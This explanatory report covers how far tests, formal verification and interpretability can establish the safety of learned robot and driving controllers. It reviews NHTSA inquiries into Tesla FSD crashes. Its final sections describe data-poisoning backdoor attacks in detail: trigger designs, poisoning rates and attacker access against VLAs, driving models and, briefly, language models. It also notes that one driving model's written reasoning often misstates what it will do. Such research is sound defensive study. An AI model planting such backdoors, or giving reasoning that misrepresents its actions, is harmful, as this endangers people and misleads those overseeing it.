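Learned controllers sometimes keep working when conditions change. Guo and colleagues selected three LIBERO-Plus tasks because π0.5 did especially badly on them. On one of these, putting a mug into a microwave, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8% of runs before any operator corrections and 99.6% after them.

Each time the operator took over, a program added the arm's positions at the start and end of the takeover to the model's next prompt, without retraining the model. The corrections came from training variants of the task, and the success rates were measured on separate test variants. After two or three takeovers at the same kind of failure, that failure often largely disappeared.

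This is good evidence that a capable general-purpose model can cope with changes of camera angle and starting pose that make many specialised ones fail. However, the 99.6% is for one task, not for LIBERO-Plus as a whole. Astra also makes far fewer decisions than a model that chooses every small movement, because it only occasionally sets a goal pose for the gripper and other software moves the arm there. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine work needing continuous correction is still beyond this method. On a harder task, attaching a camera to a tripod, corrections raised Astra's success rate from 0% to 50%.

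The result suggests that some failures of cloned models such as X-VLA come from narrow training rather than from anything inherent in learned control, but it doesn't make these models' behaviour any easier to predict.

### How much a clean test record proves

Even a realistic test can only establish so much by counting. Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

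$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one run fails.

In the turning study, the recorded human drives passed all 57 turns on AlpaSim. By this rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Gao and colleagues give 94% as the lower limit of the pass rate because they use a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.

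The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. HUGSIM has 792 combinations of turn and start, drawn from only 22 places. A model that passed them all would seem to have a failure rate below 0.4%, but if the outcome depended mostly on the place, the real sample size would be closer to 22 and the upper limit about 13%. The same caution applies to Astra's result, because some of its runs must have repeated test variants. Measuring a success rate of 99.6% takes more than 200 runs, and the three LIBERO-Plus tasks had only 78 variants between them.

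The test situations must also be typical of those in which the model will be used. X-VLA could have passed thousands more runs from the standard LIBERO starting positions without anyone learning that it usually fails when the object is moved a few centimetres. Simulators make large numbers of runs practical, but the resulting limit applies only to driving in that simulator. Because an update can change the outcome in many scenarios, a cautious tester has to start counting runs again after each update.

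### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. For a controller, the property might be that a car starting anywhere within a metre of the lane centre stays on the road for the next ten seconds. The usual method is reachability analysis, which the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes as computing approximate sets of the states a system can reach.

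The calculation starts with a set $X_0$ of possible starting states. It also needs the network $\pi$, an equation $f$ for how the machine moves, and a set $W$ of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind. At each step, the program computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach next:

$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) \;:\; x \in X_t,\; w \in W \,\}$$

If none of the sets up to step $T$ overlaps the unsafe region, no start in $X_0$ can lead to an unsafe state within $T$ steps. No number of test runs could establish that. An overlap doesn't prove that an unsafe state can be reached, because the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones.

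A small example shows how the computed ranges become too large. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the lane centre, and the controller halves the deviation $x$ at each step by applying a correction $u = -0.5x$. The next deviation is $0.5x$, so it is at most half a metre. A crude program stores only the two ranges, −1 to 1 for $x$ and −0.5 to 0.5 for $u$. It adds them and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it has not recorded that $u$ always opposes $x$. After ten steps, its range extends about 58 metres either side, while the true deviation is less than a millimetre.

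Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other. CORA, a verification tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), does this with zonotopes, shapes that express all the quantities in terms of shared unknowns. For example, if $x = \alpha$ and $u = -0.5\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, their sum is exactly $0.5\alpha$.

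The network itself is harder to handle. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $z$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the program can enclose the output in the band $0.5z + 0.25 \pm 0.25$, but this adds a new uncertainty. Or it can treat positive and negative inputs as separate cases, which is exact but doubles the number of cases. Thirty such units can produce more than a billion cases.

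Verification gets harder as models get larger. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachability methods are limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. A network with three layers of 100 neurons has about 20,000 weights between those layers. Most VLAs have billions of parameters, and the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion.

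Verification tools continue to improve, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the aim as comparing the tools' speed and scalability objectively. The competition covers open-loop properties, such as whether a network still labels an image correctly when someone adds a little noise. A controller is harder to verify because each output changes the next input, so errors in the computed sets accumulate.

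A faster tool would still need a precise description of the inputs. Speeds and distances are easy to describe this way, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show a pedestrian. A proof that covers slight changes in the brightness of one image doesn't cover images of the next street. In traffic, the equation for what happens next must also model how other people will react, so the proof is only as reliable as that model.

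Instead of verifying a large planner, the 2025 study of generative planners adds a small tracking controller, verifies that, and uses it to certify the vehicle's motion from a range of starting states. Statistical methods handle larger networks but give weaker guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, assumes that test data are interchangeable with training data, and data from a machine that responds to its own actions often violate this assumption.

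### What researchers have found inside VLAs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity $h$ as a sum of a few "features" from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the network's activity that represents one feature, $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. If a feature is active whenever the gripper closes on an object, a researcher can strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

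Researchers can, to some extent, steer vision-language-action models (VLAs) through their internal representations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) cites Häon and colleagues (2025), who did this with a VLA, and Khan and colleagues (2025), who used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions for steering the model Magma. Other studies separate general features from memorised ones.

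Naming a feature from the network's internal activity alone is risky. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a robot can complete a task without any general understanding of it, so its network may not contain clear concepts that carry over to new situations. The study therefore compares features with events extracted separately from recordings of the robot's behaviour, which makes the labels more trustworthy. But a feature that matches past events can still behave differently in a new scene, and no method yet uses a list of features to calculate a limit on the failure rate.

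More specific questions have got clearer answers. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from words to actions in π0.5, they found that the model often relied on a remembered location. Gao and colleagues also tested WA-JEPA, which often drove straight past its turn. When they changed the command from left to right at T-junctions, the end of its plan rotated by less than 1 degree, compared with about 80 degrees for UniAD and AutoVLA. They traced the command through the network and found that it changed the internal activity that represents the plan but had almost no effect on the plan itself.

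The cause was probably in the training data. In 78% of the turns WA-JEPA learned from, the car's past motion already showed that it was turning, so the model seldom needed the command. When the team set the command to "straight" in 300 recorded test turns, the plan still followed the driver's turn in 279. A tester could have found this fault before any closed-loop test, because changing the command requires only a recorded scene, but the tester would have had to suspect that input first.

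Some models also write out their reasoning, but it can be a poor guide to what they will do. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence before every plan. Within 25 metres of a turn on its route, the sentence mentioned a turn only 9.5 to 17% of the time. When the sentence gave the wrong direction, the plan mostly still followed the navigation instruction. The plan kept the current speed after a sentence about stopping, yielding or following another car, just as it did after one about going ahead, so a safety driver who relied on the text to know when the car would brake would often be wrong.

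## What has gone wrong on public roads?

Crashes and traffic violations on real roads are an important source of evidence, alongside simulator tests. Most of the public record concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Tesla also runs a small fleet of robotaxis, and Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in 11 US metropolitan areas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the main US regulator, investigates possible defects and can press for a recall.

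### How far the systems learn from human driving

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the company's robotaxi software a "generalized AI solution" that needs no detailed local maps, according to Reuters (2026). Tesla has posted on X that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla whether a series of such claims, including this post, is accurate.

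The claim doesn't follow from the mileage. Cars can cover a great distance without Tesla recording or training on most of it. Even if the training data include a rare event, the model may handle it badly.

Tesla's training also involves more than copying drivers. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers, whose work included marking good and bad driving in video from cars using FSD and reporting problems to engineers. Bad driving by the software may therefore come from the recordings, but it may also persist because nobody prioritised correcting it.

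Waymo learns from human driving too. For example, it trained the forecasting models in its 2025 scaling study on data from its safety drivers. But it also maps each city in detail before launching there, and a map can help check what the cameras appear to show. Tesla differs less from Waymo than Musk suggests, since former employees told Reuters that Tesla spent months filming and labelling the streets of its Austin robotaxi zone.

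Mapping doesn't prevent every violation either, because a map can't show whether a bus has stopped to let children off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 2,000 Waymo cars.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2.88 million vehicles into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other traffic. Other reports describe cars entering oncoming lanes or going straight on from a lane marked for turning.

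By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain the causes and the failure mechanism by 19 January 2026. The inquiry was still active in May 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on the cause.

Some of the violations may be copied habits, since people also run red lights and cut across lane markings. Copying is a weaker explanation for the cars that stopped completely and then drove into the junction on red. A misleading cue could explain those. For example, drivers often set off when the car beside them does, and a model that had learned to do the same would go too early whenever the next lane got a green arrow first.

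Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the junction contributed to them. Its arrangement of traffic lights might have been rare in the training data, or the map might have contained an error. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but NHTSA does not describe the change.

The December request could help separate these explanations. For each crash, NHTSA asked how the software had classified the traffic light, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the software had registered a red light and planned to go anyway, the fault probably lay in how it chose actions, but if it had registered the red light as green, the fault came before that stage. Some drivers complained that the display showed the wrong colour, but complaints alone can't establish how often that happened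 or why.

### Fog, glare and dust

NHTSA began its inquiry into poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. Tesla had started switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It had also added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

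NHTSA then raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the number may be higher than nine.

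Missing situations are an obvious suspect, and here the regulator has asked for the relevant figures. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA requested the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the data used to train and test two versions of the warning software. Very low numbers would support this explanation, but they wouldn't rule out two others:

- The cameras may not capture enough information. If glare hides the car ahead completely, more recordings from the same cameras won't reveal it, just as more silent recordings won't reveal a siren. NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.
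- The threshold for a warning may be too high. Raising it reduces false alarms and unnecessary braking, but the software then misses more real problems. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false alarms and what trade-offs it had observed.

Even a correct warning may not have the intended effect. Tesla also had to explain why a 2024 update changed the colour of one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Its answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. Neither this inquiry nor the one into traffic violations appears to have led to a recall by early December.

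An earlier investigation into a series of collisions with emergency vehicles led Tesla to recall cars with Autopilot, its older and simpler driver-assistance system, in 2023. The remedy improved the detection of inattentive drivers and added more alerts, but it does not explain why the software failed to avoid the vehicles. NHTSA is still examining whether the remedy was sufficient.

### Speeding

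Of these violations, speeding looks most like a habit copied from human drivers. In October 2026, NHTSA began to review a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The regulator hasn't decided whether to investigate, and Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) puts the deadline at around 21 January 2027.

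Similar complaints go back to the start of Tesla's robotaxi service. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Tesla about videos that appeared to show one car speeding and another using the wrong lane.

Five former labellers told Reuters that video from cars using FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated the problem as a low priority. One described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, but the accounts fit the idea that FSD continued to speed, as human drivers commonly do, because nobody made much effort to stop it.

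Some of the speeding may instead have come from a setting that engineers chose deliberately. One employee said that cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a "Mad Max" mode, which allows more aggressive driving. In school zones, the car may not have registered that the lower limit was in force, since it often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing. Four incidents and three videos can't show which explanation is right.

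### Was the software driving?

An investigator has to establish that the model caused the car's movement before looking for a fault in the model. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two crashes in October 2025 in which the model's role is still unclear. One Tesla stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and another stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. In each case another vehicle hit the stationary car, and a driver died.

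The news site Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports that suggest a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. If the software stopped the cars, it may have reacted to a misleading cue, such as a shadow that looked like an obstacle. But the drivers may have braked, or the cars may have broken down.

Even when records show that driver assistance was on, they may not show which system it was. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). The record lists the system as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which could mean either of two quite different products.

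A driver's account of a crash can be misleading. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on at a junction where all traffic has to turn right, and hit a house. A 76-year-old woman inside died. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but a federal investigation suggests that it was not to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out. Because driving models miss turns in simulation, the crash could easily have been mistaken for a real example of that failure.

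The car's data provided evidence against that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, found that FSD had been engaged but that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already given a similar account on X, adding that the pedal was still pressed after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

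NHTSA is also investigating the Katy crash. The Associated Press counts this as one of 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology. Because that total includes a crash still under investigation, it can't be used as a count of software failures.

Drivers' suspicions about a car's electronics can also be hard to confirm. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas after finding no evidence that the alleged flaw caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*).

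### What company safety statistics compare

A well-documented incident can prove that a failure happens, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how far the cars drove with the system on and how many incidents went unreported. Dividing 58 incidents by 2.88 million cars gives no useful rate, because many of those cars may rarely drive with FSD on. NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage, and the agency cautions that it has not adjusted the data for exposure, as a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) points out. In both FSD inquiries, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the mileage.

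Tesla does publish its own comparisons. In July 2025, its chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that the figure compared two different kinds of crash:

$$\text{claimed ratio} = \frac{\text{miles per crash with airbags deployed (Tesla)}}{\text{miles per crash needing a tow truck (all cars)}}$$

Many crashes that need a tow truck aren't severe enough to set off the airbags. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters counting only airbag crashes on both sides, and the ratio fell from ten to about three. Tesla now claims a ratio of seven, which excludes Autopilot but is still based on mismatched crash types.

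The corrected ratio of three doesn't mean that the software is three times safer either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over to avoid a danger that FSD created and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's figure leaves out the crash. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

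Drivers also choose where to use FSD, and they mostly choose highways. Suppose that both FSD and human drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three in towns. If FSD does 90% of its driving on highways, it averages $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$ crashes per million miles. People who drive half their miles in towns average 2.0. FSD would appear to have 40% fewer crashes, although it is no safer on either kind of road. A human was also supervising FSD throughout, so the comparison is between supervised software and human drivers.

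Tesla has used other doubtful figures abroad. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Tesla told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure based on replacing every vehicle in the United States with a Tesla using FSD.

A safety figure averaged over several software versions may also be a poor guide to the latest one. Former labellers told Reuters that each FSD update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse. The distance between driver interventions rose and fell without consistent improvement. The planner updates in *ContinualDrive* had similarly mixed effects.

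Waymo's comparisons are more careful. The company compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and matches crashes by severity. It also publishes the results in peer-reviewed journals and points out their shortcomings. This makes the comparisons much better evidence about crash rates, but crash rates leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

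## How can poisoned training data change what the model does?

An attacker can also plant a misleading cue in the training data. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

The crude version makes the model worse at everything. If someone uploads hundreds of demonstrations with wrong actions to a shared collection, a robot trained on it may drop things all day. That does harm, but ordinary tests will reveal it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, sets it off. Writing $a^*$ for the action the attacker wants and $\pi_{\text{clean}}$ for the model that clean data would have produced, the attacker aims for

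$$\pi(a \mid o) \approx \pi_{\text{clean}}(a \mid o) \;\text{ without the trigger}, \qquad \pi(a^{*} \mid o) \approx 1 \;\text{ with it}$$

A test set that doesn't contain the trigger checks only the left-hand condition, so a poisoned model can pass it easily.

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and craft a misleading input for a finished model. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) did this to a forecasting model by slightly changing how a nearby car moved, so that the model failed to predict a collision. Clean training data doesn't protect against this, because the attack exploits errors the model already makes rather than one the attacker chose in advance, as with a backdoor.

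### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only contribute some of the training data. Shared robot datasets make this easy. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) reports that the community collection on LeRobot, an open platform for robot learning, combined 481 datasets containing about 22,900 episodes. Contributors control the images, instructions and actions in their own uploads, and nobody can guarantee that every contributor is honest.

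A carmaker that trains on its customers' recordings also takes data from strangers. Someone could poison that data without breaking into any computer, by driving their own car oddly or staging a scene in front of other people's cars. This is less reliable than uploading a file, because the company chooses which clips to keep and its labellers may mark the driving as bad.

A more powerful attacker, such as an employee, an intruder or an outside labelling firm, can edit any part of the dataset but has no say in how the developer trains the model. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker is a dishonest labelling firm. They point out that the makers of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, credit an outside company, Scale AI, with labelling it.

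The most powerful attacker also controls the training or supplies the finished model. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) altered already trained models using poisoned versions of 0.3% of the trajectories, without access to the original training data. That figure can't be compared with the share an uploader would need to poison, because an uploader can't alter the model.

Most backdoors also need someone to be present later to supply the trigger, by placing an object, saying a word or driving a particular car.

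### A planted cue in a racing game

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested how much an attacker could achieve without changing any recorded actions. They used Car Racing, a simple simulated game in which the model sees a small image of the track and chooses between gas, brake, left, right and doing nothing. They added a small coloured patch to some of the images where the demonstrator had pressed the gas.

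Every altered example still showed correct driving, so a reviewer who checked only the actions would have found nothing wrong. But the patch appeared only when the correct action was gas, so it predicted gas perfectly. It was similar to the dashboard brake light that misled cloned drivers, except that the patch was added deliberately.

The team altered 5% of the gas images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. Over ten training runs, the poisoned models chose gas for 96% of images with a red patch, compared with 31% for models trained on clean data. In ordinary play, the poisoned models scored 839 on average and the clean ones 841, so those scores would have given a developer no reason to suspect poisoning.

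Poisoning more of the data barely increased the attacker's control, which was already close to complete. The model's ordinary score fell sharply once the patch was in more than 70 to 80% of the gas images, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the planted link between the patch and the gas had come to dominate training. A simpler explanation for the collapse at 100% is that the data no longer contained any example of pressing the gas without the patch, so the model did not learn to do so.

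They then gave the attacker 100 chances per run to show the trigger, either at random moments or at chosen ones:

| Average score | No trigger | Random moments | Chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Patch of random-looking noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

At a random moment the car is often on a straight, where the model might have pressed the gas anyway or can easily recover from doing so. The moments were chosen because the model was almost certain of some other action, such as turning left in a sharp bend. If only one action will keep the car on the track, replacing it takes the car somewhere the demonstrator never went, and errors compound from there. The paper's discussion calls these high-uncertainty states, but its method selects low-uncertainty ones.

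The figure of −4,732 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1,179 over 100 runs. The timed attack also requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to read the model's probabilities while it drives and insert the patch into its camera image at the right moment.

The study used one game, a small network and demonstrations from a trained program. People are less consistent than a program, and real streets vary more than a game's track, so the 2.31% figure may not apply to a real car. The patch was also pasted into the image, whereas the appearance of an object in the street changes with distance and light.

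### Backdoors in robot arms

Physical objects can work as triggers too. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on teleoperated demonstrations of sorting and packing. They altered 10% of the demonstrations, or five episodes, so that the arm dropped the item it was lifting when an ordinary-looking workshop object was in view. The attack worked in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the arm and the task. Without the trigger, the arms did their job in 80% to 100% of runs.

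A safety filter that checks joint positions, speeds and forces wouldn't stop the gripper from opening too early, because the movement is within the filter's limits. The movement is a mistake only because the task requires the gripper to stay closed at that point.

In a VLA, the written instruction can also be a trigger. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned SmolVLA to pick up a Lego brick with a cheap desktop arm. To 320 clean episodes, they added either one or three poisoned ones that linked a made-up word in the instruction to a fixed arm position. Success stayed at about 50% when the instruction didn't include the word, but when it did, success was 6.7% after one poisoned episode and zero in 90 runs after three.

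One poisoned episode made the model less reliable when it received the made-up word, but didn't teach it the planted behaviour. Much of the drop in success came from the instruction being unfamiliar, since the word had already cut the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%. The poisoned model's predicted movements were still about as close to the recorded ones as before. With three poisoned episodes, the model did learn the planted behaviour, and the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there. Each result comes from one trained model, so some of the difference between one episode and three could be chance.

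Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the arm's starting pose as the trigger. Their attacker alters 10% of the demonstrations and later has access to the arm, as a maintenance technician would. On five tasks with a real arm, five poisoned models failed in about 90 to 98% of runs from the trigger pose, while their success rates without the trigger fell by only a few percentage points. The main comparison leaves out unpoisoned models started from the same pose. Small changes to the starting position can make unpoisoned models fail too, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate the poisoning caused.

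#### Redirecting a whole task

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a different task, which may take hundreds of correct movements in a row. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), attempts the harder attack. When a particular object is in the scene, the robot is meant to pick it up and put it on a plate, even though the instruction asks for something else.

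With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the new method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of runs, averaged over four vision-language-action models (VLAs) and four sets of LIBERO tasks. The best earlier method, BackdoorVLA-VT, reached 15.5% at the same poisoning rate.

| Model, with the trigger present | Attacker's task done: earlier method | Attacker's task done: new method | Original task failed: no poisoning | Original task failed: earlier method | Original task failed: new method |
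|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 10.6% | 75.3% | 32.3% | 93.7% | 98.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.8% | 79.0% | 5.8% | 70.3% | 94.7% |
| π0 | 17.9% | 78.3% | 8.7% | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| π0.5 | 16.6% | 80.3% | 5.9% | 72.3% | 89.1% |

The earlier method was therefore already good at making the robot fail its original task. With all the methods, the robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object. The earlier methods mostly failed after that, while the robot was carrying the object or putting it down.

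Huang and colleagues had far more power than an attacker who uploads a few demonstrations. They had full access to the model's internals, tailored the trigger to the model and controlled the fine-tuning. In one set of tests on OpenVLA-OFT, the complete method reached 86.4%. It still reached 68.8% with the tailored trigger and simpler fine-tuning, but only 20.4% with an ordinary trigger and the special fine-tuning. Controlling the fine-tuning helped, but the tailored trigger mattered more, and tailoring it also required access to the model. An uploader who doesn't know which model a developer will train can't expect anything like 78%.

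The method was less reliable on a real arm. After training on 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs with the trigger present. It failed the original task in 72 of those runs, but it also failed in 32 of 80 runs without the trigger.

### Traffic as the trigger

On the road, an attacker can't usually edit another car's camera images, and a printed pattern may become unrecognisable as the car approaches. Chen and colleagues therefore used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. In one of their tests in the MetaDrive simulator, the labelling firm had altered the recorded actions and the rewards in 10% of the data. When two cars passed the victim's car at the same time, one on each side, it suddenly turned left.

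They compared a behaviour-cloned driver with drivers trained by offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from recordings but uses a reward for each action. COptiDICE is one such method.

| Share of trips failed | Cloned driver, no trigger | Cloned driver, trigger | COptiDICE, no trigger | COptiDICE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy map | 33% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium map | 45% | 71% | 15% | 100% |
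| Hard map | 35% | 31% | 33% | 100% |

The cloned driver was less affected. On the hard map, the trigger still pushed it well off its usual path, but it failed no more trips than before. This is only weak evidence that cloning resists poisoning, because the driver already failed 21 to 42% of trips when trained on clean data.

A planted behaviour can also start when no attacker is present. In a simpler version of the attack, ordinary traffic that resembled the trigger made the poisoned COptiDICE driving model fail 78 to 100% of its trips.

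#### Poisoned forecasts

An attacker can also corrupt the forecasts that a planner relies on. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) showed that adding a small number of poisoned scenes to the training data could be enough to do this, even if the attacker doesn't know what kind of forecasting model the victim uses.

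*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compares several triggers on AutoBot, a forecaster trained on nuScenes. The attacker wanted AutoBot to predict that a car would brake whenever a second car behaved in a chosen way. A trigger based only on the second car's position worked badly. With 30% of the scenes poisoned, the forecasts missed the attacker's target by about 3.4 metres on average, and the error on ordinary scenes rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. The trigger probably worked badly because the clean data had many scenes with a car in the same position and no braking, so the model was trained on contradictory examples.

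Combining position with a manoeuvre worked much better. Changing 5% of the data was enough to plant the behaviour without greatly increasing ordinary error. It worked even when the second car was behind the car whose path the model was forecasting, where it should hardly matter. Forecasters that react to irrelevant vehicles by accident have the same weakness. These tests measured forecasts, so they don't show how often a planner would have acted dangerously on them.

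In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video. A separate action module, trained only on clean human driving, uses the world model's internal predictions to plan the car's path. The poisoned clips trained the world model to predict that a delivery rider in yellow coming towards the car would soon vanish. When such a rider appeared, the world model predicted a clear road, and the action module planned to drive on.

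When 2.5% of the training clips were poisoned, the rider disappeared from the forecast and the car planned to keep going in 70.0% of test scenes. With 5% poisoned, this happened in 86.2% of scenes, compared with 12.5% for a model trained on clean clips. The usual measures of video quality and planning error did not reveal the attack. Inspecting the action module's training data would not have revealed it either, because the attacker did not alter that data.

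The learned cue was also broader than intended. At the 5% rate, a rider in blue set off the same failure in 24.6% of scenes and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The test covered only one combination of world model and action module. It was also open-loop, so a car that saw the rider again a moment later might still have braked.

### Does the share or the number matter?

Nearly all these studies report a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Adding clean data gives little protection if an attacker needs only a fixed number of altered recordings, but reporting a rate makes large collections seem safer, since 1% of a huge collection is a lot of recordings to fake.

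A simple calculation shows when each view is right. Suppose $n$ poisoned recordings contain the trigger along with the attacker's action. Among $N$ clean recordings, a fraction $f$ happen to contain the same trigger, always with some other action. In the combined data,

$$P(\text{attacker's action} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{n}{n + fN}$$

If the trigger never occurs naturally, $f$ is zero and the probability is 1 for any $N$. If it occurs in one clean recording in 10,000, then 250 poisoned recordings give a probability of 99.6% among 10,000 clean ones, but only 20% among 10 million. The share of recordings that are poisoned therefore matters for a common trigger, such as a car in a certain place, and much less for a made-up word. These probabilities describe only the data, and a network might still fail to learn a pattern that appears in a handful of examples among millions.

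Language models seem to learn such patterns. In a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which Bühler and Schutera cite, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the share of poisoned data matters, an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes in the LeRobot collection to match the 1% that worked on SmolVLA. If the number of poisoned episodes matters instead, three might be enough, or 0.013% of the collection.

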